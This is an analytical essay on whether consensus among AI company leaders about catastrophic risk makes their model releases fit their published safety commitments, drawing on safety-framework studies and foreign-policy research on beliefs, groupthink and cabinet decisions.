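# Whether agreement among AI company leaders about risk predicts releases that match their stated safety beliefs

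## What the question asks and how it can be tested

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build some of the most capable AI models in the world, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk of xAI has spoken in similar terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects these warnings. All three companies have continued to release stronger models.

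The question is whether AI companies whose leaders agree about risk are less likely to release the kinds of models they said they would hold back. Such a release would be inconsistent with what the company said, but a leader can consistently warn about AI's dangers and still build it. He may think that careful people should build it first, or that this year's model is still too weak to do the damage he fears from its successors.

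Agreement among leaders about risk could make a company's releases more or less consistent with their stated safety beliefs. Leaders who share the same fear might not press for exceptions, but they also might not point out that the current plan breaks last year's promise. Agreement could also make no difference if a rival's launch date determines the decision.

### What the terms mean

A stated belief is what a company or its leaders said, before a release decision, about catastrophic risk or how they would respond to it. An explanation published with the model does not count, because its writers already knew the decision. A release decision is a choice to release, delay, restrict, withdraw or shelve a model. A pause in training is not a release decision, because a company can stop training its next model while still selling its current one. Congruence is the fit between a release decision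 and what an earlier stated belief required or ruled out.

Leadership means the people who can make, block or reverse a release: the chief executive, founders, senior research heads, board and any controlling owner. It excludes most employees, including safety researchers whose views may be well known but aren't binding. The decision unit is the person, group or coalition with the authority to commit the company to a decision and keep others from reversing it. This unit may be smaller than the leadership.

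A test needs to distinguish consensus about risk from consensus about action. The first is agreement among a company's leaders on how likely and how serious a catastrophe is. The second is agreement on what that risk requires the company to do. Two founders can both put the chance of disaster at 20% and still disagree about what to do, because one wants to stop and the other wants to move faster than less careful competitors. Leaders can also agree on action while disagreeing about risk. A worried founder and a sceptical investor might both want to hold a model back, the founder out of fear and the investor to protect the company's reputation. Consensus about risk therefore can't predict a particular release without an assumption about what the risk requires.

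A company's clearest statements of what it thinks the risk requires are in its safety framework, a set of published rules linking measured model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving real help to a person making a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place, and it should wait if it cannot supply them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) tabulates Meta's unusually blunt version, which was to release moderate-risk models with suitable safeguards, not release high-risk models, and stop developing critical-risk ones.

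Senior executives usually decide whether to approve a release, with advice from a safety officer or committee. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, and the leadership decided. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they make a go or no-go decision, but Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final say or a veto. Several companies have since revised their frameworks.

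### Why counting decisions will not settle it

No published study appears to test directly whether agreement among leaders makes releases fit stated beliefs better. The closest is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues examined the eight promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

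So follow-through varies a great deal between companies, and that variation needs explaining. But a zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may keep a promise about security without describing how. They also did not measure agreement among leaders. Most of the promises concern reporting, research and security, so the scores are little help in judging whether a company should have released a given model.

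In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) address the question less directly. They coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for the AI risks each one acknowledges. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The sample omits several leading developers because they are not publicly listed, and acknowledging a risk does not show that a company is acting on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks are also scarce, partly because most frameworks are recent and there is no standard external audit.

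Suppose someone counted how often companies' release decisions match their stated safety beliefs. In this invented example, companies whose leaders agree about risk match in 7 of 10 decisions, and companies whose leaders disagree match in 5 of 10. In that case, agreement would appear to predict releases that match stated beliefs.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables of counts, gives the probability that chance alone would divide the matches at least this unevenly, with the totals fixed at 20 decisions and 12 matches. There are 125,970 ways to pick which 12 of the 20 decisions are the matches. In 44,100 of them, each group gets exactly six. The other 81,870 are all at least as uneven as seven against five, so if agreement made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur with a probability of about 0.65. With groups this small, if the divided leaderships matched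 in five decisions, the agreed ones would have to match in all ten for the probability to fall below the customary 0.05.

Agreement could still be useful. A true difference between 70% and 50% would matter a good deal, but ten decisions per group are too few to detect it reliably. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level would require about 93 decisions per group by the standard formula, or about 103 with a correction that brings the formula closer to Fisher's test. The whole industry has probably not made 186 release decisions to which a clear earlier promise applied. The calculation also treats the decisions as independent, but ten releases approved by the same chief executive under the same framework provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

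### From a belief to a prediction

The alternative is to examine single decisions closely. The political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett describe a way to do this, the congruence method, which scholars have often used to study foreign policy. It requires much less inside information than fully reconstructing how a decision came about.

In January, an imaginary company publicly promises not to release any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen until outside testers have checked the safeguards. In June, its own tests show that its new model can do this. In September, it releases the model.

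The investigator first establishes the leaders' stated belief from sources that predate the decision, here the January promise and what the leaders said around that time. Under that promise, the investigator predicts that from June onwards, no release will go ahead without outside testing. The investigator then compares this prediction with what happened. The September release fits if the testers finished in August, but not if they never started.

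A match between a stated belief and a release decision is worth investigating, but it doesn't show that the belief caused the decision. Something else may have produced both. For example, a company threatened by a regulator might have published a safety promise and waited until September to release its model, both to placate the regulator. Or the company may have sincerely held the belief but would have waited anyway because it lacked the chips to serve the model before September. Investigators can test these possibilities by looking for documents and testimony that connect the belief to the decision step by step, a method political scientists call process-tracing. Where the documents don't exist, investigators can ask what the same company would have done without the belief. This method is weaker, but it guards against accepting the first explanation that fits.

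The last step, which people tend to skip, is to ask what other decisions would also have fitted. The January promise is compatible with a three-month delay, a two-year delay or cancelling the model, so it cannot explain why the company picked September. But it is not compatible with a June release, so it does separate restraint from business as usual, which is the distinction that matters here. If the company had promised only to take safety seriously, releasing the model in June, in September or never would all have fitted, and the fit would have been worthless as evidence.

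George and Bennett also distinguish between a belief's effect on diagnosis and its effect on choice. A belief can shape what information a leader looks for and how alarming he finds it. It can also make him favour some options over others once he has understood the situation. Leaders do not always choose according to their beliefs, because they also need support from colleagues, have to compromise and work under outside constraints. An AI company could therefore spend months testing a model for the danger its leaders fear, find the results worrying, and release the model anyway. The testing would be good evidence that the belief shaped the leaders' diagnosis, but no evidence that it shaped their choice.

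A single decision that matches a person's belief is weak evidence that the two are linked. The evidence is stronger when the same person's decisions match their beliefs many times, as in Stephen Walker's study of Henry Kissinger's negotiations over Vietnam.

### Telling a motive from a justification

Leaders may also cite a belief because it makes a decision sound better. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied this problem in the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam in gradually increasing steps and then to send in large ground forces. Officials at the time kept comparing Vietnam with Korea, where the United States had gone to war in 1950; Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938; and Dien Bien Phu, where the French lost their decisive battle in Indochina in 1954. Khong asked whether these comparisons guided the decisions or whether officials used them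 afterwards to defend what they had chosen.

From interviews and declassified documents, Khong worked out what each comparison implied on six points:

1. what kind of situation this was
2. what was at stake
3. what response it called for
4. whether that response was morally acceptable
5. how likely it was to succeed
6. what dangers it carried

He then compared the answers with the options officials had. Korea and Munich both counted against staying out of the war, but both were also compatible with heavier options that the government rejected, such as immediate, continuous bombing. So up to this point the method could not be used to distinguish between the two, and either could have been the motive.

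The Korean and Munich comparisons differed on the sixth point. China had entered the Korean War, so officials who had Korea in mind feared that hitting North Vietnam too hard would bring China in again. Munich gave them no reason for that fear and, if anything, was a reason to hit hard. Of the two, only Korea can therefore explain why officials chose the mildest form of intervention. The archives and interviews also show that officials did fear Chinese intervention. Khong concluded that the Korean comparison had the most influence on the two decisions.

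The same reasoning applies to a model release. A belief that drove the decision should explain its details, including the awkward ones. If leaders say they delayed a model because they feared cyberattacks, the version they finally release should have tighter limits on hacking than on unrelated uses such as tax advice, and people inside the company should have been arguing about hacking before the announcement. If the delay ends on the day a competitor launches, with no change in the safeguards, that suggests another reason for it. Khong could use declassified government papers, but researchers studying AI companies mostly have interviews, court filings, leaks and the companies' own accounts, so their conclusions will often have to be less firm than his.

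### Four verdicts

Every company case needs the same five entries: the belief and its date, what the belief ruled out, the evidence that the leaders agreed or disagreed beforehand, who decided, and one of four verdicts. The evidence of agreement should predate the release because leaders have a strong incentive to remember being united after a success, and some will remember having had doubts after a public failure.

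- Match: the company did what the belief required, at a moment when it could have done something the belief ruled out.
- Mismatch: the company did what the belief ruled out and left the wording of its commitment as it was.
- Match only after a rule change: the decision fits the new wording, but the company revised its commitment shortly before or after the decision, and the old wording would have ruled the decision out.
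- Cannot be told: the belief was too loose to rule anything out, or the facts are missing or in dispute.

A simpler scheme, with only matches and mismatches, would let a company score a perfect record by editing its promises before a release. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a panel of seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, which the panel called "moving the goalposts". The reviewers were grading the companies for the latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against catastrophic risk from AI.

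That phrase is a judgement by reviewers, several of whom are prominent critics of the companies. Anyone can check whether a company changed its wording by comparing the two versions, but it is much harder to establish why. A company may revise a rule because it has learned that the rule was badly designed. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell such a correction from a retreat when the company publishes neither a log of its changes nor its reasons for them. The verdict "match only after a rule change" is therefore only about the order of events, not the company's motive. The case should also include any reasons the company gave at the time.

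### How a case can mislead

The first problem is that a stated belief can be so vague that any release fits it. Safety frameworks are more specific than speeches, but often not by much. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to actions as serious as pausing development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable, but xAI itself would decide whether they were. Meta's test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the result depends on what other models can already do, and a model passes more easily when its competitors are more dangerous. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. With wording this vague, the verdict is often "cannot be told", and a claim that a company betrayed its principles needs to be based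 on a specific sentence that it broke.

Leaders can also reach consensus because the dissenters leave. Suppose six leaders split four to two over holding a model back, the two cautious ones resign, and the remaining four release the next model unanimously. A study that measures agreement on the day of that release will find a united leadership. If the release breaks a promise that the two had helped to write, the study will count the case as agreement failing to protect a belief, even though the cautious leaders had lost a dispute and left. If the leaders who doubt the risk leave instead, the study will credit agreement for caution that the worried leaders had to fight for. A study can avoid these errors only by recording who left, when, and over what. Suppressed disagreement is a worse problem because it leaves no such trace. The doubters stay but keep quiet, so the leadership looks united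 to outsiders and possibly to its own chief executive.

Lastly, people may not believe what they say in public. Saeri and colleagues note that a company can recognise a risk and manage it without disclosing it, or disclose it as a formality and do nothing about it. How far public statements depart from private belief has to be measured, but researchers rarely have records of private speech to compare them with. Saddam Hussein is an exception because he taped his meetings. When researchers scored his public speeches and the private recordings on the same four traits, such as how hostile he thought the world was, the two sets fell on the same side of the average for world leaders in 13 of 16 comparisons. The main difference was that his reasoning was more complex in private.

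That is mildly reassuring about using public statements as evidence, though it concerns one dictator's general outlook and not a promise about a particular act. AI executives also have their own reasons to slant what they say. A chief executive has to recruit researchers who worry about extinction, raise money from investors who worry about revenue, and talk to legislators who may regulate him. A warning he repeats to all three groups is better evidence of what he believes than one he gives only to people who welcome it.

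## The view that agreement at the top carries beliefs into decisions

Suppose five people at an AI company must approve each release, and tests show that the new model can help a novice with some steps in making a pathogen. If all five believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, they will probably read the result as a warning. If only two do, the other three may dismiss the test as unrealistic, and the group will keep arguing about whether there is a problem.

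Agreement also reduces the need for compromise. If two of the five want to hold the model back for six months and three want to release it now, they might settle on a six-week delay with lighter safeguards, which none of them thinks is right. Agreement also helps leaders keep waiting when the delay starts to cost money, investors complain, and engineers leave for a competitor that has launched. Leaders who agree on why they are waiting can hold out longer than a group in which one senior member wanted to release all along and can now point to the losses.

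This mechanism is plausible, but leaders who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether to delay a release. The argument is therefore strongest when leaders agree on what to do, or when they agree about the risk and have already set a rule for how to respond to a bad test result.

Most of the evidence on whether leaders act on their beliefs comes from foreign policy, where governments eventually open their archives.

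### Kissinger's writings and his bargaining

In the early 1950s Nathan Leites, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, described the beliefs behind Soviet leaders' political behaviour as an "operational code". Alexander George, who later described the congruence method, restated Leites's work in *The "Operational Code"* (1967) as general questions that a researcher can ask about any leader. Some are philosophical and concern whether politics is mostly conflict or mostly harmony, how predictable it is, and how much one person can control. The others are about means, such as how to choose a strategy, how to limit risks and when to act.

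Walker (1977), in *The Interface Between Beliefs and Behavior*, applied the approach to Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor who later negotiated with North Vietnam for President Nixon. Walker found that Kissinger's conduct of the negotiations matched his academic writings. The writings implied a view of politics close to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to hold out whatever the other does. They also implied a consistent set of responses to an opponent's moves, so Walker could compare the writings with the whole negotiation instead of one decision.

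There are good reasons to think that Kissinger's beliefs mattered. He had written them down as a scholar, before he had this policy to defend. He was near the top of the foreign policy hierarchy, so his beliefs could affect policy. Other officials were recommending different policies, so he had real alternatives. Walker treats Kissinger's position and the competing recommendations as necessary conditions for the test.

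The competing recommendations mean, though, that the officials around Kissinger were divided, and the policy fitted his beliefs anyway. The study is evidence that a powerful person's beliefs can become policy, which the claim about agreement requires, but it does not show that agreement helped.

The fit between Kissinger's beliefs and his conduct in the Vietnam talks also has a rival explanation. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis Of the Vietnam Negotiations* (1977) modelled the talks of 1968 to 1973 using the preferences of the two sides. It offers two interpretations of how one stage of the talks ended, and under both, the best American strategy included announcing that the United States would rather prolong the war than capitulate. If that is right, a negotiator with a quite different philosophy might have taken the same hard line. To attribute that line to Kissinger's beliefs, an investigator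 would have to find moves that could be predicted from his writings but not from the game.

### Bush and Clinton in four conflicts

Later researchers made the method more systematic by counting verbs. Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, took 12 speeches by George H. W. Bush and 8 by Bill Clinton. Trained coders sorted the verbs by whether they described the speaker's own side or somebody else, and then scored each action from −3 to +3:

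| Type of verb | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward | +3 |
| Promise | +2 |
| Appeal or support | +1 |
| Oppose or resist | −1 |
| Threaten | −2 |
| Punish | −3 |

The indexes are calculated from these codes. If 71% of a president's verbs about others are cooperative and 29% are hostile, his image of the world scores 0.71 − 0.29 = +0.42, which was Bush's average. Another index measures how readily a president moves between words and deeds. It is 1 minus the gap between the shares of words and deeds among the verbs about his own side, so a president with 75% words and 25% deeds scores 0.5.

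Bush and Clinton were much alike. Both saw the world as fairly friendly, and neither changed much over his time in office. But Bush relied more on promises and Clinton more on rewards, and Bush scored 0.50 on switching between words and deeds, compared with 0.74 for Clinton. Walker and colleagues therefore predicted that the Bush administration would be less cooperative and less flexible in a conflict.

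They tested this on Panama and the Gulf War under Bush, and on Haiti and Bosnia under Clinton. Using reports in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, they scored what each side said and did on the same scale. They then added up everything the United States did between one move by the opponent and the next, which gave 159 American moves.

The results supported the prediction about flexibility. Bush's administration was about equally hostile whether the opponent had just been cooperative or hostile, while Clinton's adjusted its response. In Haiti, the average American move scored +0.40 after a cooperative move by the opponent and −10.07 after a hostile one, but in Bosnia the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The prediction about cooperation had less support, since the two administrations' moves did not differ in average hostility.

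Walker and colleagues concluded that leaders' beliefs matter most when their country is far stronger than its opponent and has little at stake. AI company leaders make release decisions with a great deal of money at stake and competitors close behind, which suggests their beliefs may matter less.

One weakness of the comparison is that no conflict appears under both presidents. Clinton may have responded more flexibly to Haiti because it was different from Panama. Walker and colleagues checked that the opponents were about equally hostile during the four conflicts, but they had no data on relations before each president took office.

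They also assumed that a president's public speeches express the beliefs of his whole administration. This assumption hides the difference between a united administration and a divided one, which is the issue here. It is also doubtful, because a comparison of Lyndon Johnson's public statements on Vietnam with his advisers' private memoranda found differences between his views and theirs.

### Who was in the room

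In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) studied whether the hawks and doves among the advisers at a meeting affected what the president decided. They collected the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers, from Truman in 1947 to Reagan in 1988, and divided them into 104,504 separate contributions by 1,134 people. About 29% of the meetings were formal meetings of the National Security Council, and the rest were informal.

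Most of the people in the meetings had never answered a survey about their views, and judging them by the policies they supported would have been circular, so Jost and colleagues estimated their views from their biographies. In surveys from the Cold War, American foreign policy elites had answered 15 questions about such things as containing communism by force and whether the war effort in Vietnam had been too limited. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict those answers from a person's party, sex, decade of birth, education, and military, combat and diplomatic experience. They then applied the model to the people in the meetings, correcting for the period when Democrats were the more hawkish party.

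The resulting score reflects how hawkish people with a similar background tended to be. It will be wrong about individuals, but it did predict what officials recommended. Those in the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those in the 20th.

The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual (anything from a threat to the use of force) and 248 cooperative. Jost and colleagues estimated that, with other factors held fixed, the expected number of conflictual decisions rose more than sixfold as the average hawkishness of everyone who spoke went from its lowest to its highest value. When they counted only the advisers and gave more weight to those who spoke more, the number more than tripled. Both estimates compare the two extremes of hawkishness, so replacing one adviser would matter much less.

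Surprisingly, the president's own hawkishness had no consistent relationship with the decisions. But the sample included only eight presidents, so one unusual president could have distorted the result.

Presidents choose their advisers, and one who already wants a confrontation can appoint hawks or leave doves out of the meeting, as Johnson did with Vice President Hubert Humphrey in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation in Vietnam. But if advisers' views only reflected the president's, one would expect hawkishness to vary less within administrations than between them, and it varied at least five times as much within them. Jost and colleagues also controlled for the topic of the meeting. In a separate analysis, they ignored the meetings and looked only at the most senior officials in office each month. The United States was still more likely to be involved in military disputes when those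 officials were more hawkish.

This is the best evidence that beliefs near the top of an organisation reach its decisions. But it shows little about agreement, because Jost and colleagues measured the average view in a meeting, not how widely the views differed. If hawkishness is scored from 0 to 10, four advisers who all score 5 have the same average as two who score 1 and two who score 9. If they all speak equally often, the model predicts the same decisions from the united group and the divided one. To test the claim about agreement, a researcher would also have to measure the spread of views and see whether decisions follow the average more closely when the spread is small.

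One finding counts against the idea that beliefs need agreement to have an effect. In a hand-coded sample of 258 meetings, 64% included some debate, and presidents asked for advice in about a third of their contributions. So advisers' views affected policy even though open disagreement was normal. If AI companies work in a similar way, replacing two cautious board members with two optimists should change what the company releases, even if the board argues just as much as before.

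### Talk for some people and action for others

The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson gives a different reason to expect division to cause trouble. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), he notes that organisations can't meet every demand placed on them. An organisation can respond by satisfying some people with what it says, others with what it formally decides, and others with what it does.

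In an AI company, the safety researchers may want a promise to pause at a certain level of danger, while the sales staff and investors want the next model released by spring. The company can publish the promise and still release the model. On Brunsson's account of hypocrisy, the promise can make the release easier, rather than merely fail to influence it, because it satisfies people who might otherwise have fought the release. A company could therefore make its strongest safety statements just when it is acting against them.

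Brunsson contrasts organisations that reflect conflict with organisations built for action. To act together, people must commit to one course, and they do this more readily when they share a view of the world and don't keep reopening the alternatives. This supports the last part of the mechanism, that leaders who agree can stick to a position that requires sacrifice. It would also explain why division produces mismatches between stated beliefs and releases, since one faction may get the statement it wants while the other gets the release it wants.

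However, agreement among leaders does not remove conflicting demands from outside, such as those of regulators who want caution and investors who want growth. Leaders who agree about everything still have the same reason as a divided leadership to talk about caution to regulators while acting on investors' demands. They may even find this easier, since nobody at the top will object.

Business scholars have studied a related question under the name of strategic consensus, meaning managers' shared understanding of their organisation's priorities. *To Agree or Not to Agree?* (2011), a meta-analysis by Kellermanns and colleagues, found that organisations with more consensus performed better on average. That fits the idea that agreement helps people carry out a plan. But performance doesn't measure whether a company's decisions match its stated beliefs. A company that broke an expensive safety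 promise and took its competitor's customers would count as a success on most measures of performance, and agreement among its leaders might help it do so.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists of the Manhattan Project faced a question closer to the one AI companies face. Some of them worried that an atomic bomb might produce enough heat to start a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. They could not settle this with an experiment, so they relied on calculations, which convinced them that it would not happen. They tested the first bomb in July 1945.

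Accounts differ on whether the project's leaders had set a numerical limit on the risk of ignition. People often say they would have stopped if the chance was above three in a million. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* traces the figure to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who was recalling a conversation with Arthur Compton, the former leader of the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. In her account, Compton would have stopped if the chance had been higher than about that figure, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division, flatly denied this in 1976, saying that ignition was impossible and that the question did not involve probabilities.

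AI Impacts thinks Compton probably accepted such a limit, because he lived for three years after the article appeared and never disputed it. This is weak support, since Compton may not have read the article or may not have thought a magazine story worth correcting. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), he recalled insisting on a firm conclusion that the bomb could not explode the air or the sea, and he gave no such figure. It is also suspicious that the calculated risk fell just under the limit.

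All of these accounts date from long after the test, so none of them records a belief stated before the decision. They therefore can't establish whether the decision followed the supposed threshold. There is better evidence that the fear affected what the physicists investigated, since they did the calculations before they tested the bomb. It is unknown whether the fear would have affected their choice, because they never got a bad answer that required them to give up the bomb during a war with Nazi Germany.

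Bethe and his colleagues could agree because their theory let them answer a frightening question with a calculation that others could check. As AI Impacts points out, AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, so leaders at an AI company who agree about it may only have similar intuitions.

In the 1970s, biologists agreed to restrict some genetic research even though they disagreed about how dangerous it was. They feared that combining DNA from different organisms might create dangerous pathogens, and in 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a halt to certain experiments. Berg later said that the committee's own members thought there was probably little or no danger, though nobody could rule it out. According to AI Impacts, scientists observed the halt, and in 1975 a conference replaced it with strict guidelines.

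### Reagan and the treaty of 1987

Ronald Reagan's belief is much better documented. In his second inaugural address, in January 1985, he said that the United States sought the total elimination of nuclear weapons. His administration was divided over how to deal with Moscow. George Shultz, the secretary of state, wanted to negotiate, but Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, and his assistant secretary Richard Perle deeply distrusted arms control.

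In October 1986, at a summit in Reykjavik, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on Reagan's planned missile defence system to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Reagan believed strongly in both abolition and missile defence, and when he had to choose, he chose missile defence. A united cabinet that shared both beliefs would have faced the same choice, so division in the cabinet is a poor explanation for the failure.

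Fourteen months later, in December 1987, the two leaders signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. If division had been holding Reagan back, the treaty should have come after the sceptics left, and at first sight it did. William Casey, the hawkish director of the CIA, resigned early that year, Perle left in the spring, and Weinberger left in November.

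But the dates don't support this explanation. The two governments announced an agreement in principle in September, while Weinberger was still in office. He hadn't opposed its main term either. In 1981, he had supported Reagan's offer to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own equivalents. Many people at the time thought Perle had designed this "zero option" for Moscow to reject, and Moscow did reject it for years.

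Gorbachev made most of the concessions. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for limits on missile defence, and in July he agreed to give up the Soviet missiles in both Asia and Europe. These concessions therefore explain the treaty better than the changes in the cabinet do, though those changes may have made the details easier to settle.

Reagan's belief may still have mattered when Gorbachev accepted the offer. Many American conservatives opposed the treaty, and a president who had made the offer only for show could have added a new condition instead of signing. But the treaty is weak evidence that his wish for abolition had shaped policy. It did not cover long-range missiles or bombers, so an official who wanted to keep nuclear weapons forever but remove the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe could also have signed it.

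## The view that agreement hides doubts and open dispute protects beliefs

A unanimous vote for a release shows only that nobody voted against it. Of the five people who must approve it, two may think the model needs more testing but keep quiet because the chief executive has already said he wants to launch. Each of the two sees four colleagues who look satisfied. All five vote in favour, and nobody mentions that the company promised last year to finish the tests first.

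This kind of silence can do harm, because an old promise has little effect unless someone in the meeting is willing to bring it up.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of how agreement hides doubts in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of American foreign policy failures. One was the CIA's attempt in 1961 to overthrow Fidel Castro by landing Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, which failed within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, opposed the landing in private memoranda but said little in meetings, and later reproached himself for his silence.

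Janis thought that several conditions encourage groupthink, including high stress and members with similar backgrounds and ideologies. The only condition he considered necessary was that the group be at least moderately cohesive. In a cohesive group, members like one another and value belonging.

*Resolve, Accept, or Avoid* (Hermann, Stein and colleagues, 2001) describes the usual result as premature closure. Someone with authority proposes a course of action early. The other members support it to avoid a quarrel or a loss of standing, and the group adopts it without seriously examining its faults or comparing it with alternatives.

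Hermann and colleagues add that members must be more attached to the group than to any other body with a stake in the decision. An official on a government task force may admire the other members, but his department decides whether he gets promoted, so he will speak up for its interests. By the same reasoning, an AI company founder who has worked with the other leaders for years has more reason to keep quiet than an outside director with a separate career.

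The theory has many critics. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, objected that it deals mainly with major fiascoes. Even if eight out of ten disastrous decisions came from cohesive groups, that would not show that cohesion was to blame if eight out of ten successful decisions did too. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews other critics, who wanted to modify the theory or replace it. One proposed replacement was prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger gambles when they are trying to avoid a loss. That could explain some reckless decisions without any pressure to conform. Others doubt that the way the group deliberated caused some of Janis's fiascoes. But Hermann and colleagues point out that none of the critics has defended uncritical acceptance of a single option as a sound way to decide.

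### Avoiding, resolving or accepting disagreement

Hermann and colleagues treat avoiding conflict as one of three ways a group can handle disagreement. Their account applies only where the group itself makes the decision, not where a chief executive can overrule the others.

| What the group does with disagreement | Members' main loyalty | Whose agreement the group needs | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
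| Avoids it | The group | Nobody openly objects | The option that dominated from the start |
| Resolves it | Outside the group | Everyone's | Deadlock, or a solution that all come to prefer |
| Accepts it | Outside the group | A majority's or other agreed share's | The option of one faction |

When everyone must agree, each member has a veto, so the group has to take each member's objections seriously. The group is more likely to find a solution if its members respect one another and one of them acts as a broker, repeatedly proposing ways to resolve their differences. Under majority rule, members can ignore the people who disagree with them most and try to persuade the undecided. A faction is less likely to get its way if a respected minority feels strongly and everyone expects to work together again.

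Members of a cohesive group can still voice doubts. If the leader invites objections and the group is used to hearing them, members who are loyal to one another may search harder for a solution they can all accept. Hermann and colleagues therefore put much of the blame for premature closure on leaders who suppress dissent and groups that discourage it.

### Britain, Sweden and Israel

In August 1938, British intelligence reported that Germany planned to invade the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, by October. Eighteen of the 21 cabinet members met on 30 August. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, began by recommending that Britain keep Hitler guessing about whether it would fight, and Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, endorsed the idea. Only two people spoke unequivocally for giving Hitler an explicit warning instead. Chamberlain then declared the cabinet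 unanimous, and nobody objected.

By late September, Hitler had given Chamberlain written demands, and Chamberlain proposed accepting them. This time Halifax opposed him. With the two most senior men on different sides, the ministers discussed several options and adopted a new one. Chamberlain would write to Hitler urging a negotiated compromise, and if Hitler refused, the official who delivered the letter would give him a firm warning.

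Hermann and colleagues count this as a solution that everyone came to prefer, but Britain didn't stay firm for long. Five days later, Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement, which gave the Sudetenland to Germany.

The Swedish government found a Soviet submarine aground in a restricted military zone on 28 October 1981. The next morning, officials from the foreign and defence ministries met with the supreme commander of the armed forces. An expert in international law argued so convincingly for one course of action that the group did not fully explore any other.

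Then Swedish experts detected radiation outside the hull, which suggested that the submarine carried nuclear weapons. Sweden was neutral and insisted on keeping such weapons out of its territory. It asked to inspect the torpedo tubes, but the Soviet government refused and strengthened its naval forces just outside the restricted waters. On 4 November the prime minister called together ministers, diplomats, officers and the leaders of the two main opposition parties. Some wanted to hold the submarine until the Soviet side allowed an inspection, and others wanted to tow it out to sea and ignore the question of nuclear weapons. Swedish custom required a consensus, and the group agreed to tow the submarine out without inspecting it, but also to protest and publicly condemn the Soviet Union for entering Swedish waters with a ship that probably carried nuclear weapons.

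Hermann and colleagues attribute this compromise partly to a broker. But they had no direct evidence of one and inferred it from the compromise itself, so the case can't show that brokers help. The outcome also resembles what Brunsson calls hypocrisy, because one side got the strong words and the other got the action.

In May 1967, Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's military chief of staff, argued on 23 May for immediate action to keep the country's deterrent credible. Abba Eban, the foreign minister, wanted to consult the United States first, and President Johnson had asked Israel to wait 48 hours. Under questioning, the military leaders conceded that this delay would not be critical, and the cabinet voted unanimously to wait.

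By 28 May, after an all-night meeting, the cabinet was evenly split over whether to attack. During a recess, Israel received messages from Washington that encouraged hopes of an international naval force and warned against acting alone. The prime minister and several others changed their votes, leaving only one minister opposed to waiting. Israel went to war on 5 June.

These cases illustrate the three models but do not test them, although the same journal issue includes a wider analysis of 65 cases.

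### Resolved and suppressed disagreement

All three groups reached a unanimous decision at some point, but the unanimity meant different things. The British officials who wanted to warn Hitler in August did not challenge Chamberlain's claim that everyone agreed. The Swedes found terms that both sides could support. The Israelis who wanted to attack had argued their case in full, and agreed to wait because they thought they still had time. Hermann and colleagues think these Israelis never changed their minds, and classify the unanimous vote of 23 May as a victory for one faction.

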